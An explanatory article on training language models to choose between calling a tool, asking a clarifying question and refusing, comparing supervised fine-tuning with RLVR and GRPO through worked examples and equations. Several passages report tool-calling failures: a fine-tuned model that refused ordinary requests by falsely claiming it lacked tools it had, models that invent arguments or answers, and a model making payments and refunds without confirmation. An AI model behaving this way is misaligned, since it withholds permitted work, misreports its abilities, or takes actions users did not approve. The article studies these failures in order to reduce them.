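# Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards and supervised fine-tuning for teaching a language model to call tools

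## Tool calling and the choice between calling, asking and refusing

Tool calling, or function calling, lets a language model use external software. A language model produces only text, so it cannot itself look up today's weather, search a company's records or issue a refund. But it can write a structured request, called a *tool call*, for a program that does these things, called a *tool*. The software that hosts the model can then run the tool and return the result. AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, depend on tool calling.

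A model with tools also has to decide whether to call one. If the user has left out a detail that the tool needs, the model should ask for it. If no tool fits, or if the model should not help with the request, it should refuse. Developers have two main ways to teach this choice. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to copy labelled examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

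### How a tool call works

The developer first describes each tool in a *tool schema*, which gives the tool's name, its purpose and its parameters, and marks which parameters are required. A simplified schema for a weather tool could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "get_weather_forecast",
  "description": "Weather in one city, today and for the next seven days.",
  "parameters": {
    "city":  {"type": "string"},
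    "units": {"type": "string", "enum": ["celsius", "fahrenheit"]}
  },
  "required": ["city"]
}
```

The city is required here and the units are optional. The host software places the schema in the model's prompt as ordinary text. Anthropic's developer guide *Define tools* shows the template: a sentence telling the model that it has tools, formatting rules, and the schemas, followed by the developer's instructions. Schemas therefore use part of the model's limited context, and developers pay for them as input, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*.

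Suppose the user now types "Get weather for San Francisco". The model replies with a short piece of JSON that names `get_weather_forecast` and gives "San Francisco" as the city. The model does not run any tools itself. The host software reads the JSON, runs the lookup, and sends the model a second request containing the whole conversation plus the result, say 15 degrees and partly cloudy. The model then writes a sentence for the user, or another call if the task needs one.

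Because the schema is supplied in the prompt, a developer can add a tool without retraining the model. A deployed model may well have access to tools that were not part of its training.

Developers can partly control whether a model calls a tool. Anthropic's interface has one setting that forbids calls, one that lets the model decide, and two that force a call. With the company's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, the two settings that force a call return an error. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, even a light hint in the prompt to use the tools before responding makes calls more frequent. But none of these controls determines how the model should handle a particular request.

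### The same tool, five requests

The weather example comes from *Accelerate agentic tool calling with serverless model customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tutorial on RLVR. It contrasts "Get weather for San Francisco", which requires a tool call, with "Get the weather", which requires a clarifying question. Three more requests complete the range of *action classes*, the kinds of response the model can give.

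| Request | Right response | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Get weather for San Francisco" | Tool call | The tool fits and the city is there |
| "Get the weather" | Clarification | The tool fits but the city is missing |
| "Book me a hotel in San Francisco" | Refusal for inability | No tool makes bookings |
| "Find me a foggy night in San Francisco for a burglary" | Refusal for harm | The tool fits but the purpose is criminal |
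| "What causes fog?" | Direct answer | The model can answer from general knowledge |

"Get the weather" is an *underspecified request* under this schema because the city is required and the user hasn't named one. The model should call the tool if the user had mentioned San Francisco two messages earlier, or if the developer had made the city optional and the host software filled in the user's location. OpenAI advises developers not to make the model fill in arguments that their own code already has. The model therefore has to learn to compare the request and the earlier messages with the schema, rather than answer every short weather request with a question.

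The two refusals also depend on different things. The refusal in the third row would be a mistake if the model had a hotel-booking tool, and the model can work out that it lacks one from the list of schemas. The burglary request would be unacceptable whatever tools the model had. The schemas don't help the model recognise harm, since the weather tool could help the burglar, so it needs a standard of acceptable use from elsewhere in its training or instructions. A good score on one kind of refusal is therefore weak evidence about the other, but work on tool calling does not always separate them. AWS puts harmful and out-of-scope requests into one class, labelled "refuse". *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a widely used test of the choice between calling, asking and refusing, covers only inability.

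A direct answer, given without calling a tool, can be correct or made up. Anthropic lists stable knowledge, creative tasks and ordinary conversation as cases where its Claude models answer directly. A direct answer is also right when the information is already in the conversation, for instance from an earlier call. But a model that replies "18 degrees and sunny" to "Get weather for San Francisco" without calling a tool has made the weather up. Ross and colleagues built *When2Call* entirely from requests that need live information, a database or some specialised tool, so that a direct answer is always a fabrication. This makes scoring straightforward, but the test does not measure unnecessary tool calls, such as calling a tool to find out what causes fog.

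### What the errors cost

An *invented argument* is probably the hardest error to notice. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude model asked "What's the weather?" without a location might call the weather tool for "New York, NY". The call is well formed, and the tool returns accurate information about the wrong city. Some interfaces can guarantee that a call obeys its schema, but that doesn't prevent this error, because "New York, NY" obeys the schema. Anthropic adds that its Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to notice that a value is missing and ask for it.

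An *invented tool* is easier to catch, at least when its name matches nothing on the list. OpenAI's sample host code raises an error for any function name it does not recognise, so the failure is visible and the call has to be retried. The software cannot catch the other form of tool hallucination, in which the model calls a real tool that does not do the job. Ross and colleagues give the example of a model that can access a database of student records and is asked for the students' grades. A call to the records tool would run without an error but would not return the grades.

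The harm a wrong call does depends on the tool, ranging from a moment wasted on an unneeded weather lookup to money lost on a mistaken refund. In *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) list financial loss, failed execution and leaked information among the consequences. They also point out that in a long task, one bad call corrupts the state that later steps build on.

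Overly cautious errors do less harm individually, but the harm adds up. A needless question ("Which city do you mean?" after the user has named San Francisco) takes up a turn, and if the agent is working unattended, it may stop the job until somebody checks on it. A needless refusal leaves the job undone even though the right tool was available, and the user may conclude that the system cannot do it. Researchers have tended to worry more about incautious errors. Zhou and colleagues define a tool-calling decision failure as either a call where some other action was right, or a direct answer where a call was right. This definition excludes needless questions, though their training reward penalizes them.

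Most of the openly available 2024 models that Ross and colleagues tested tended not to say when they could not answer, and often called a tool when they should have asked the user a question. The researchers thought the likely cause was the training data, because public tool-calling datasets held many examples of calls and few of a model declining to call when it had tools. A model can also ask too often. If it asked before every action, it would never make up a missing detail such as a city, but people would not want to use it.

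### Two ways to train the choice

A language model works in *tokens*, chunks of text that are often about as long as a short word. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, one is added to the end, and the process repeats. Calls, questions and refusals are all strings of tokens, so which one the model produces depends on the probabilities it assigns to them rather than on a separate mechanism.

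A *policy* is the model viewed as a probability distribution over whole responses to a request. Suppose that for "Get the weather" a policy puts 70% of its probability on calls with a guessed city, 25% on asking which city, and 5% on everything else. Training should move probability from the calls to the question. Much of the difficulty is in doing this without also making the model ask when the user has written "Get weather for San Francisco".

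Developers first train a model to predict the next token on a vast body of text. *Post-training* is the further training that turns this model into a useful assistant. The first stage leaves gaps in tool use. In *Beyond Next-Token Prediction*, Vissa, Mane and colleagues (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, tasks in simulated versions of two workplace programs, Jira and Confluence. Without further training, its calls had roughly the right shape, but it entered wrong values, omitted required fields, or stopped after looking something up without making the required change.

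SFT and RLVR are both forms of post-training. In SFT, someone supplies the correct response to each training request, such as the JSON call for the first weather request and "Which city?" for the second, and training raises the probability of each token of that response. In RLVR, the model samples several responses to each request (eight in the AWS tutorial). A program called the *checker* scores them, usually against a stored *reference answer*, and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. If six of the eight guess a city and two ask for one, a suitable checker rewards the two that ask. Both methods require knowing the right answer, but RLVR uses it only to grade the model's own attempts.

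Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name RLVR in *Tülu 3*, in November 2024, for the last stage of an openly published training recipe. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores responses with a second neural network trained to predict which ones people prefer. Lambert and colleagues replaced that network with a program that gave a reward only if the response was verifiably correct. The roughly 30,000 training prompts were school and competition mathematics problems, where the program compared the final answer with the known one, and instructions with checkable constraints. None involved tools. The stage followed SFT and preference training, and its effects were modest. The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of grade-school mathematics, while its average on safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

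Lambert later wrote in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the idea is not new, because updating a model according to whether its answer was correct is almost the definition of reinforcement learning. He considers the harder part to have been doing this to a language model without damaging its general abilities. The practice also predates *Tülu 3*. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who reviews the field each year, dates the wave of such training to OpenAI's o1 model in September 2024.

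*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) spread the approach. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a model that had completed only its first stage of training, skipped SFT, and rewarded it only for correct final answers and a fixed output format. The model's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company published the method and released the models for anyone to download. Refinements to the algorithm followed, and *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) surveys several of them. By the end of 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training.

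The model trained without SFT, however, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was hard to read. For the finished DeepSeek-R1, the company went back to using both methods, with SFT on a few thousand worked examples before the reinforcement learning and another round of SFT partway through. Developers who train a model to use tools can also combine the two.

Tool calls suit RLVR because a program can compare a tool's name and arguments with the right ones, much as it can check the answer to a sum. Questions and refusals are free prose, which is harder to check. RLVR may also discourage them, because asking for a city and admitting that no tool fits are both ways of holding back from answering. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), a position paper, lists reduced abstention, or less willingness to hold back, among the method's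 side effects.

AWS nonetheless recommends RLVR for teaching this choice, arguing that SFT "can struggle to generalize" the decision beyond the patterns in its training data. Generalization matters because developers keep adding tools, each with its own required parameters, and no training set will contain them all. In AWS's tutorial, the model trained with RLVR did better than the original model on tools absent from training. But AWS didn't train a model with SFT for comparison, so the test doesn't show how SFT would have done on the same requests.

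## Labelled examples and how supervised fine-tuning learns from them

Each training example for teaching a model when to call a tool, ask a question or refuse contains a request, the schemas of the available tools, and a reference answer. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards both rely on the reference answer. The people who build the dataset therefore decide which response each request should get, and the model can learn their mistakes.

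### Building an example of each kind

Most examples are synthetic, meaning that one language model writes them to train another. Much later work on tool calling builds on the dataset from *APIGen* (Liu, Hoang and colleagues, 2024). The Salesforce team collected 3,673 working tools and had language models write requests with matching calls. A program discarded calls that were badly formed or used a nonexistent tool or parameter, then ran the rest. A second language model judged whether the results answered the requests. Between 34% and 84% of the candidates passed these checks, depending on which model wrote them. The team released about 60,000 of those that passed.

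Ross and colleagues turned calls like these into examples of asking and refusing for *When2Call*. They made up to three examples from each request that needed a tool. For a tool that books flights and requires an origin, a destination and a date, the results could look like this:

| Request | Reference answer | Change to the original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Book a flight from Paris to Rome tomorrow" | A call with all three values | None |
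| "Book a flight leaving Paris tomorrow" | "Where would you like to fly to?" | Destination dropped |
| "What is the baggage allowance on my flight from Paris to Rome?" | "I'm sorry, I can't look up baggage rules." | New request on the same subject |

For the second kind, a program picked one required parameter from the schema. A language model, Mixtral 8x22B, then rewrote the request without that value and wrote a question asking for it. The instructions prohibited phrases such as "a specific location", which would reveal the omission. For the third kind, Mixtral read the schema and wrote a related request that the tool could not serve. Unrelated requests would be too easy, since a flight-booking tool is easy to rule out when the user asks for a poem.

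Ross and colleagues dropped a parameter from a request only when the tool had at least two required ones, so that the request kept some content. Their data could not include "Get the weather", because the city is the weather tool's only required parameter. A model trained on this data would see no requests this bare, so it would have to generalize from the other examples to ask for the missing information.

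The second request in the table comes from *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents*, by Greenstein, Karnin and colleagues (2026). They work in the opposite direction, filling in a complete call first and then having a model write a request for it that leaves out one or more required values. In their experience, the call and the request agree better in this order. They also include remarks such as "How are you?", which need no tool.

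An easier way to make an example where the model refuses because it lacks the right tool is to delete that tool from the list. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) did this to 7,500 of the Salesforce requests in *Hammer* and made the reference answer an empty list of calls. A model trained on these examples learns to make no call, but the label contains no message to the user. None of these recipes produces refusals of harmful requests, which need their own examples.

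### Why calls dominate, and what a model learns from that

Public tool-calling data contains few questions to the user and few refusals, partly because of how it is built. Liu and colleagues checked their examples automatically by running the calls, which doesn't work for a question because there is nothing to run. Their pipeline also rejected calls with missing required values, so it was likely to filter out underspecified requests. The four categories in their dataset differ in how many tools are available and how many calls the request needs, but every category ends in at least one call.

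If every training request that comes with tools ends in a tool call, the model can lower its loss by always making one. An 8-billion-parameter model that Ross and colleagues trained on public data made a tool call on 738 of the 1,062 test requests where it should have asked the user a question.

Fine-tuning can also make a model stop calling tools when it should. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on about 15,000 public conversations and 6,000 of their own, which covered office-assistant tasks. They tested it on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used set of tool-calling tests. Before training, the model made a call on all 400 of the simplest Python requests. After training, it answered 374 of them without a call, and 255 of those replies included a claim that it had no access to the tool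 it had just been given. It still solved over 99% of new office tasks similar to its training tasks, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the problem.

The researchers traced the problem to the public data. About 780 conversations from one dataset contained stock refusals such as "I don't have access to tools that...", and the model had learned to respond this way to almost any request for a computation. After the researchers removed these conversations, the model called tools again. But they had also removed most of the examples of justified refusal, and every remaining public conversation contained a call. On BFCL requests where none of the tools fitted, the model now correctly made no call 75.0% of the time, down from 88.8% before any training. Otherwise, it tended to pick the tool closest in subject and invent what was missing. For example, when asked for an *external*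 rate of return, it called a tool that computes the internal one.

Kovalenko and Redchych tried two fixes. They first added tasks in which the right tool had been deleted, with a short refusal as the reference answer, but the score stayed at 75.0%. They then tried 1,500 requests paired with tools on the same subject that could not do the job, and the score rose to 89.6%. At least in their office tasks, deleting the tool taught the model to refuse when a tool was missing, but not when a related but unsuitable one was present. This supports Ross and colleagues' effort to write related requests.

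The second repair also made the model more likely to make payments, cancellations and refunds without asking the user to confirm. On 547 tasks with shopping tools that the model had not trained on, the number of these unconfirmed actions rose from 24 to 64. The researchers suspect that sharpening the contrast between tools that fit and tools that don't made the model more likely to act immediately when one did fit.

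Choosing how many non-calls to include is mostly trial and error. Lin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, varying the share of requests that had no suitable tool. A larger share made the model better at withholding calls but worse at making them, and about 10% gave the best overall result. Ross and colleagues, whose non-calls included questions as well as refusals, got their best results with two calls for every non-call. The right share depends on the model, the rest of the data and the test, and Lin and colleagues offer 10% only as a reference point.

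With little data, SFT can roughly teach a model to hold back when no tool is suitable. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model that Greenstein and colleagues used held back on only 1.3% of the BFCL requests with no suitable tool. After training on their 1,793 examples, it held back on 92.9%, and its calls also improved. But it correctly handled only 54.3% of the no-call requests in ToolACE, another public dataset, so a high score on one set of no-call requests doesn't reliably predict the score on another.

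### Names and wrong labels

Developers name their tools however they like, and a model can come to rely on the names it saw in training. In an example from Lin and colleagues, one tool's `timeout` parameter may take a whole number of seconds and another's may take text such as "10s". A model that has seen only the first may keep supplying a number even when the description specifies text.

Their remedy, *function masking*, replaces the names with random strings during training. The weather tool might become `xk_92f` and its `city` parameter `qq7`, and the reference answer uses the same replacements. They also randomise default values and state them in the parameter descriptions. The names no longer carry information, so the model has to read the description to work out what the tool does.

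To test the idea, the researchers masked the names in a benchmark called Seal-Tools. An existing model trained on ordinary names did much worse on the masked version, although the descriptions still contained all the information it needed. Their own model's performance dropped far less. In a separate experiment, they trained on Seal-Tools with different shares of the examples masked. Heavier masking slowed learning on Seal-Tools but improved results on another benchmark, API-Bank.

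Part of SFT's reported weakness on new tools may therefore come from the training data, and better data may reduce it without removing it entirely. Kovalenko and Redchych renamed the office tools in a third of their own conversations and added notes on which actions were irreversible, hoping that the model would learn to seek confirmation before any irreversible action. On the shopping tools, unconfirmed actions fell only from 24 to 19, a difference that could be due to chance.

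Wrong labels are a separate and common problem. *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for choosing a model for each request, includes corrections to 71 of the 506 reference calls (14.0%) in the ConFETTI dataset. In one, the user asked for the balance of a savings account, but the reference call contained the checking account number. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether a language model can build a good training set from deliberately corrupted tool-calling data.

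Requests that call for a refusal seem harder to generate than requests that call for a question. Ross and colleagues inspected 50 generated requests of each kind by hand. They found no faults in the requests that called for a question, but nine of those that called for a refusal had a fault, such as a reference to something never mentioned or a partial answer that needed no tool.

Some errors are easy to remove automatically. In *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues discarded examples whose reference call used a tool missing from the list or did not parse, which cut one set from 10,500 examples to 8,183. The wrong bank account is harder for a program to spot because that call is well formed. In SFT the model would learn to copy the wrong number, and an RLVR checker that relies on the same label would mark the correct call as wrong.

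### The loss, token by token

SFT reduces each example to a number, the *loss*, and adjusts the model to make it smaller. Let $x$ be everything in the prompt, including the schemas and the conversation so far, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of the reference answer. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model with its current weights $\theta$. A token that the model already considers certain adds nothing, and an unlikely token adds a lot. The sum covers only the text that the assistant should write, so the model does not learn to imitate users or tool results. Kovalenko and Redchych, for example, went through their 20,977 examples twice, updating the weights after every 32.

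Suppose the request is "Get the weather" and the reference answer is "Which city?". The untrained policy, as before, makes a call 70% of the time and asks for the city 25% of the time. The token probabilities might then be as follows (the figures are invented):

| Token | Probability | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Which" | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| "city" | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| "?" | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| End of reply | 0.90 | 0.11 |
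| Total | 0.036 | 3.32 |

The most likely first token is the marker that opens a tool call, with a probability of 0.70. "Which" has a probability of only 0.10 because a question could also begin with "What" or "For". After "Which", a call is very unlikely, so the first token almost determines the action class. This is often the case, but "I" can begin either a question or a refusal, and if a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, the action class may not be determined until much later.

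The rest of the loss comes from the wording. The whole reply has a probability of 0.036, which is a 0.25 chance of asking a question multiplied by a 0.144 chance of then using exactly these words. Taking logarithms splits the loss into 1.39 for the decision to ask and 1.94 for the wording. Even with a two-word question, the wording accounts for more than half the loss. If the reference answer were a longer question that the model would phrase in exactly that way once in a million times, the wording would contribute 13.8. The decision would still contribute 1.39, about 9% of the total.

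SFT makes a reply less likely if it differs from the reference, even when it is equally good. If the reference is "Which city?", training lowers the probability of "What city are you in?", which would serve the user just as well. It does the same to a call that lists the units before the city when the reference call lists the city first, although the two calls do the same thing. Zhang and colleagues count this sensitivity to order among the drawbacks of SFT. Often the only result is a model with a fixed style, which does little harm, but much of the training signal is spent on teaching that style. Ross and colleagues saw signs that their trained models had come to favour the particular phrasings in the data.

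### What SFT does to the wrong call

SFT strongly discourages the wrong call on requests in its training set, although people sometimes describe it as learning only from good examples, with nothing to discourage bad ones. The probabilities of all possible first tokens add up to one, so "Which" can gain only if other tokens lose. If training raises the probability of "Which" from 0.10 to 0.90, the probability of the marker that opens a call must fall from 0.70 to at most 0.10.

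SFT does not test what the model would say on its own. It computes the loss for each token given the earlier tokens of the reference answer. In the example, the model might still open a call one time in ten after training and fill in "New York". SFT never samples that reply, so training does not detect the invented city. It also does not detect when the model already succeeds. If the model asks for the city every time, but with "What city?", which differs from the reference wording, the loss can still fall and training will keep adjusting the phrasing.

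One possible fix is to add examples of what not to say. Kovalenko and Redchych wrote programs that turned correct responses into specific mistakes, such as acting on a guessed value instead of asking for it. They then continued training their fine-tuned model with three methods that lower the probability of a bad response. For comparison, they trained another copy for the same number of extra steps with plain SFT. None of the three methods beat plain SFT on new kinds of office task or on the shopping tools. Every version of the model scored zero on the new office tasks where two contacts had the same first name and the model had to ask which one the user meant.

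This is decent evidence that supplying wrong answers is not enough. But programs generated these mistakes, which may not be the ones the model tended to make, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would learn more from its own errors.

### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. For "Get the weather", a model might write, "The tool requires a city. The user has not given one, so I should ask." Most tool-calling datasets contain only the final response, so developers who also want the reasoning often take it from a stronger model. This is a form of *distillation*, training one model on another's outputs. SFT on such a *reasoning trace* works as before, except that the reference answer starts with the reasoning and the loss covers both the reasoning and the final response.

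To make traces, Zhang and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 single-turn requests from ToolACE and asked for reasoning followed by a call. They kept the 5,518 responses that had the right format and a correct call. In *From Failure to Mastery*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) wanted traces for harder requests, on which even a strong model often fails. When the model made a wrong call, a second model compared it with the correct one and wrote a hint that did not reveal the answer. The first model had up to three attempts at each step, and the researchers kept a trace only if every call in it was correct. Both projects checked the calls rather than the quality of the reasoning, so a trace with poor reasoning could pass if its calls were correct.

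A good argument for reasoning traces is that they spell out the comparison between the request and the schema, which is the skill a model needs for tools it has never seen. But the model may learn only to sound as if it were making the comparison. When a 150-token trace precedes a 20-token call, nearly nine-tenths of the tokens are reasoning, and the loss gives as much weight to matching a "but wait" as to matching the step that decides the action.

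Zhang and colleagues call the result "pseudo reasoning". The earlier study they cite in support is about models that work with images, not tool calling. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from tool calling. A model trained by SFT on distilled traces produced phrases such as "but wait" while reading too much into an unsuitable tool, and then failed to reject it. This kind of error matters for refusals, but one example doesn't show how often it happens.

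Measured results are slightly more favourable to traces. Using the same 5,518 examples, Zhang and colleagues trained one model on the calls alone and another on the traces and calls together. The first averaged 81.47% on BFCL and the second 82.71%, which suggests that copied reasoning helps a little. But every request in the part of the benchmark they used needed a call, so the comparison cannot show whether traces help a model to ask or refuse instead.

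Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on their 27,000 examples and tested it on BFCL conversations with something missing. Its accuracy rose from 15.5% to 41.4% where the user leaves out a required value, and from 21.0% to 49.1% where a needed tool is absent. Their data also had harder requests and longer chains of calls than most datasets, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the traces alone. Still, these are large gains in situations where SFT is supposed to be weak.

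## How RLVR learns from the model's own responses

In RLVR, the model learns from its own responses, so training can directly correct a call with an invented city. SFT cannot do this because it never samples such a call.

*DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper by DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR. GRPO simplifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, called a critic, to predict how well a response will score, then compares the actual score with that prediction. GRPO removes the critic and instead samples several responses to the same request, comparing each response's score with the group's average.

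### One step of GRPO

As before, let $x$ be the prompt, and let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a whole response $y$ ($\pi$ is the usual symbol for a policy). At the start of a step, the current model, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, generates a group of $G$ responses, $y_1, \dots, y_G$. Suppose the prompt is "Get the weather" and $G$ is 8. Three of the responses are questions about the city, and the other five are tool calls with an invented city.

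The checker gives each response a reward $r_i$. Here a question earns 1 and a call earns 0, though many checkers for tool calls also give partial credit. The algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, or 0.484. Each question therefore has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29, and each call has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The three positive advantages exactly balance the five negative ones.

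Some software divides by $G-1$ instead of $G$ when it computes the standard deviation, which would change the two advantages to +1.21 and −0.72. According to *OR Else* (2026), this convention, the group size and the variety of rewards all affect how informative the estimate is.

The advantages depend on how many of the eight responses are right:

| Right responses out of 8 | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one |
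| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes get a large boost and rare failures a large penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derives this pattern for any success rate.

The last part of the step changes the weights. In the form that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, used for DeepSeek's R1 models, training increases

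$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much more likely a response has become since the model wrote it. It starts at 1, where the update is the same as in SFT except that it uses the model's own responses instead of the reference answer and weights each by its advantage. Any wording that the checker accepts gets the same positive weight. "What city are you in?" and "Which city?" therefore both gain probability, whereas SFT would have made "What city are you in?" less likely because it doesn't match the reference.

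The clip function limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the model gave "Which city?" a probability of 0.036 when it wrote it. Raising that probability above 0.0432, a ratio of 1.2, no longer increases $J$. Likewise, if training is lowering the probability of a call that started at 0.10, going below 0.08 no longer increases $J$. The limit matters only if the developer updates the weights several times on the same batch. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes an NVIDIA model for mathematics and code that was trained with a single update per batch, so the ratio was always 1 and clipping had no effect. Guo and colleagues split each set of 8,192 responses into 16 parts and updated the weights on each part in turn. In the first reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1, they set $\epsilon$ to 10, which lets a probability rise to 11 times its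 starting value before the limit applies. They warn that a low $\epsilon$ cuts off the learning signal for many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

The term $D_i$ is an optional penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before RLVR:

$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)} - 1$$

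$D_i$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If a response has become twice as likely as it was under the reference model, $D_i$ is 0.19. Guo and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the penalty here would be about 0.0002, which is tiny compared with an advantage of 1. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. Qian and colleagues dropped the penalty when they applied GRPO to tool calls, so that the model could adapt freely to their response format. Training converged faster, and performance was comparable.

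Every token in a response gets the same advantage, because the checker scores the response as a whole. Implementations differ in how they weight the tokens, which could matter for learning to ask. The version of GRPO in *Learning to Use Tools* (Xu and Wang, 2026) averages over the tokens of each response. The opening token of a four-token question then gets a weight of 1.29/4, or 0.32, while the opening token of a 20-token call gets −0.77/20, or −0.04. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* divides by the token count of the whole group instead, so the weights of the two opening tokens stay in the ratio 1.29 to −0.77. If the model writes long reasoning before it acts, the responses have similar lengths and the difference between the two methods mostly disappears.

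### Groups without a signal

If all eight responses guess a city, every reward is 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0. If all eight ask, every reward is 1, so the mean is 1 and every advantage is again 0. In both cases, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, the request contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty. This makes sense when the model is always right, but it also means that the rewards provide no correction when the model is always wrong, even though the developer has the reference answer.

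Groups in which the responses are all right or all wrong can make up most of the training data. Xu and Wang trained a small model to use a calculator to solve Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With one variant of GRPO, 60.7% of the groups of eight responses were all right or all wrong. The model's success rate on new puzzles rose from 36% to 66% with this training. If every puzzle had been equally hard, fewer than 4% of the groups would have been all right or all wrong at either rate. Most puzzles must therefore have been either easy or nearly impossible for the model.

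Uniform groups also become more common as training goes on. In *ToolSample*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) plotted the rewards while training on tool-calling data with Qian and colleagues' method. By the middle of training, the reward variance within many groups had fallen close to zero, particularly in the parts of the score for parameter names and values. This happened even though the method gives partial credit, which makes exact ties less likely.

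Xu and Wang also ran standard GRPO, which collapsed after about 30 steps, with both reward and tool use falling. They blame the uniform groups and the division by a small, noisy standard deviation. Their other runs either removed the uniform groups or handled them with steadier scaling. The explanation is plausible, but the GRPO run also sampled at a lower temperature than the others, which makes groups more uniform, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

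### How strongly each method pushes

Suppose the model has only two options, asking and calling, and the right one has probability $p$. The model computes $p$ from a number $z$, the *logit*, as $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and training changes $z$. The slope of each method's training objective with respect to $z$ measures how strongly that method pushes the model toward the right action.

SFT maximises $\log p$, whose slope is $1-p$. The simplest form of reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward, which is $p$ when a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Its slope is $p(1-p)$. The extra factor of $p$ appears because the model must produce the right action before training can reinforce it.

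GRPO's push lies between these two when $p$ is below 0.5 and exceeds both when $p$ is above 0.5. With a large group, a right response has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and pushes $z$ up by $1-p$ times that amount. A wrong response has an advantage of $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, and lowering its probability also pushes $z$ up, by $p$ times the size of the advantage. Right responses make up a share $p$ of the group, so the average push is

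$$p\,(1-p)\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\,p\,\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives the same factor for language models in general. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) find that GRPO maximises roughly $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ when it updates the model this way.

| Method | Maximises | Push on $z$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.99$ |
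| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Expected reward | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| GRPO, large groups | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.50 | 0.099 | 0.099 |

SFT and GRPO produce equally large gradients when the right action has a probability of 50%. At 1%, SFT's gradient is ten times as large as GRPO's and a hundred times as large as that of plain expected reward. At 99%, GRPO's gradient is larger than SFT's, which is close to zero, so GRPO continues to reduce the remaining errors.

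The absolute sizes matter little because the developer can adjust the learning rate. The useful comparison is the relative weight each method gives to different requests. Davis and Recht add that, for a single request, all three objectives have the same best solution, putting all the probability on right answers. They see no general reason to prefer one objective. The differences matter when a model trains on many requests at once for a limited time.

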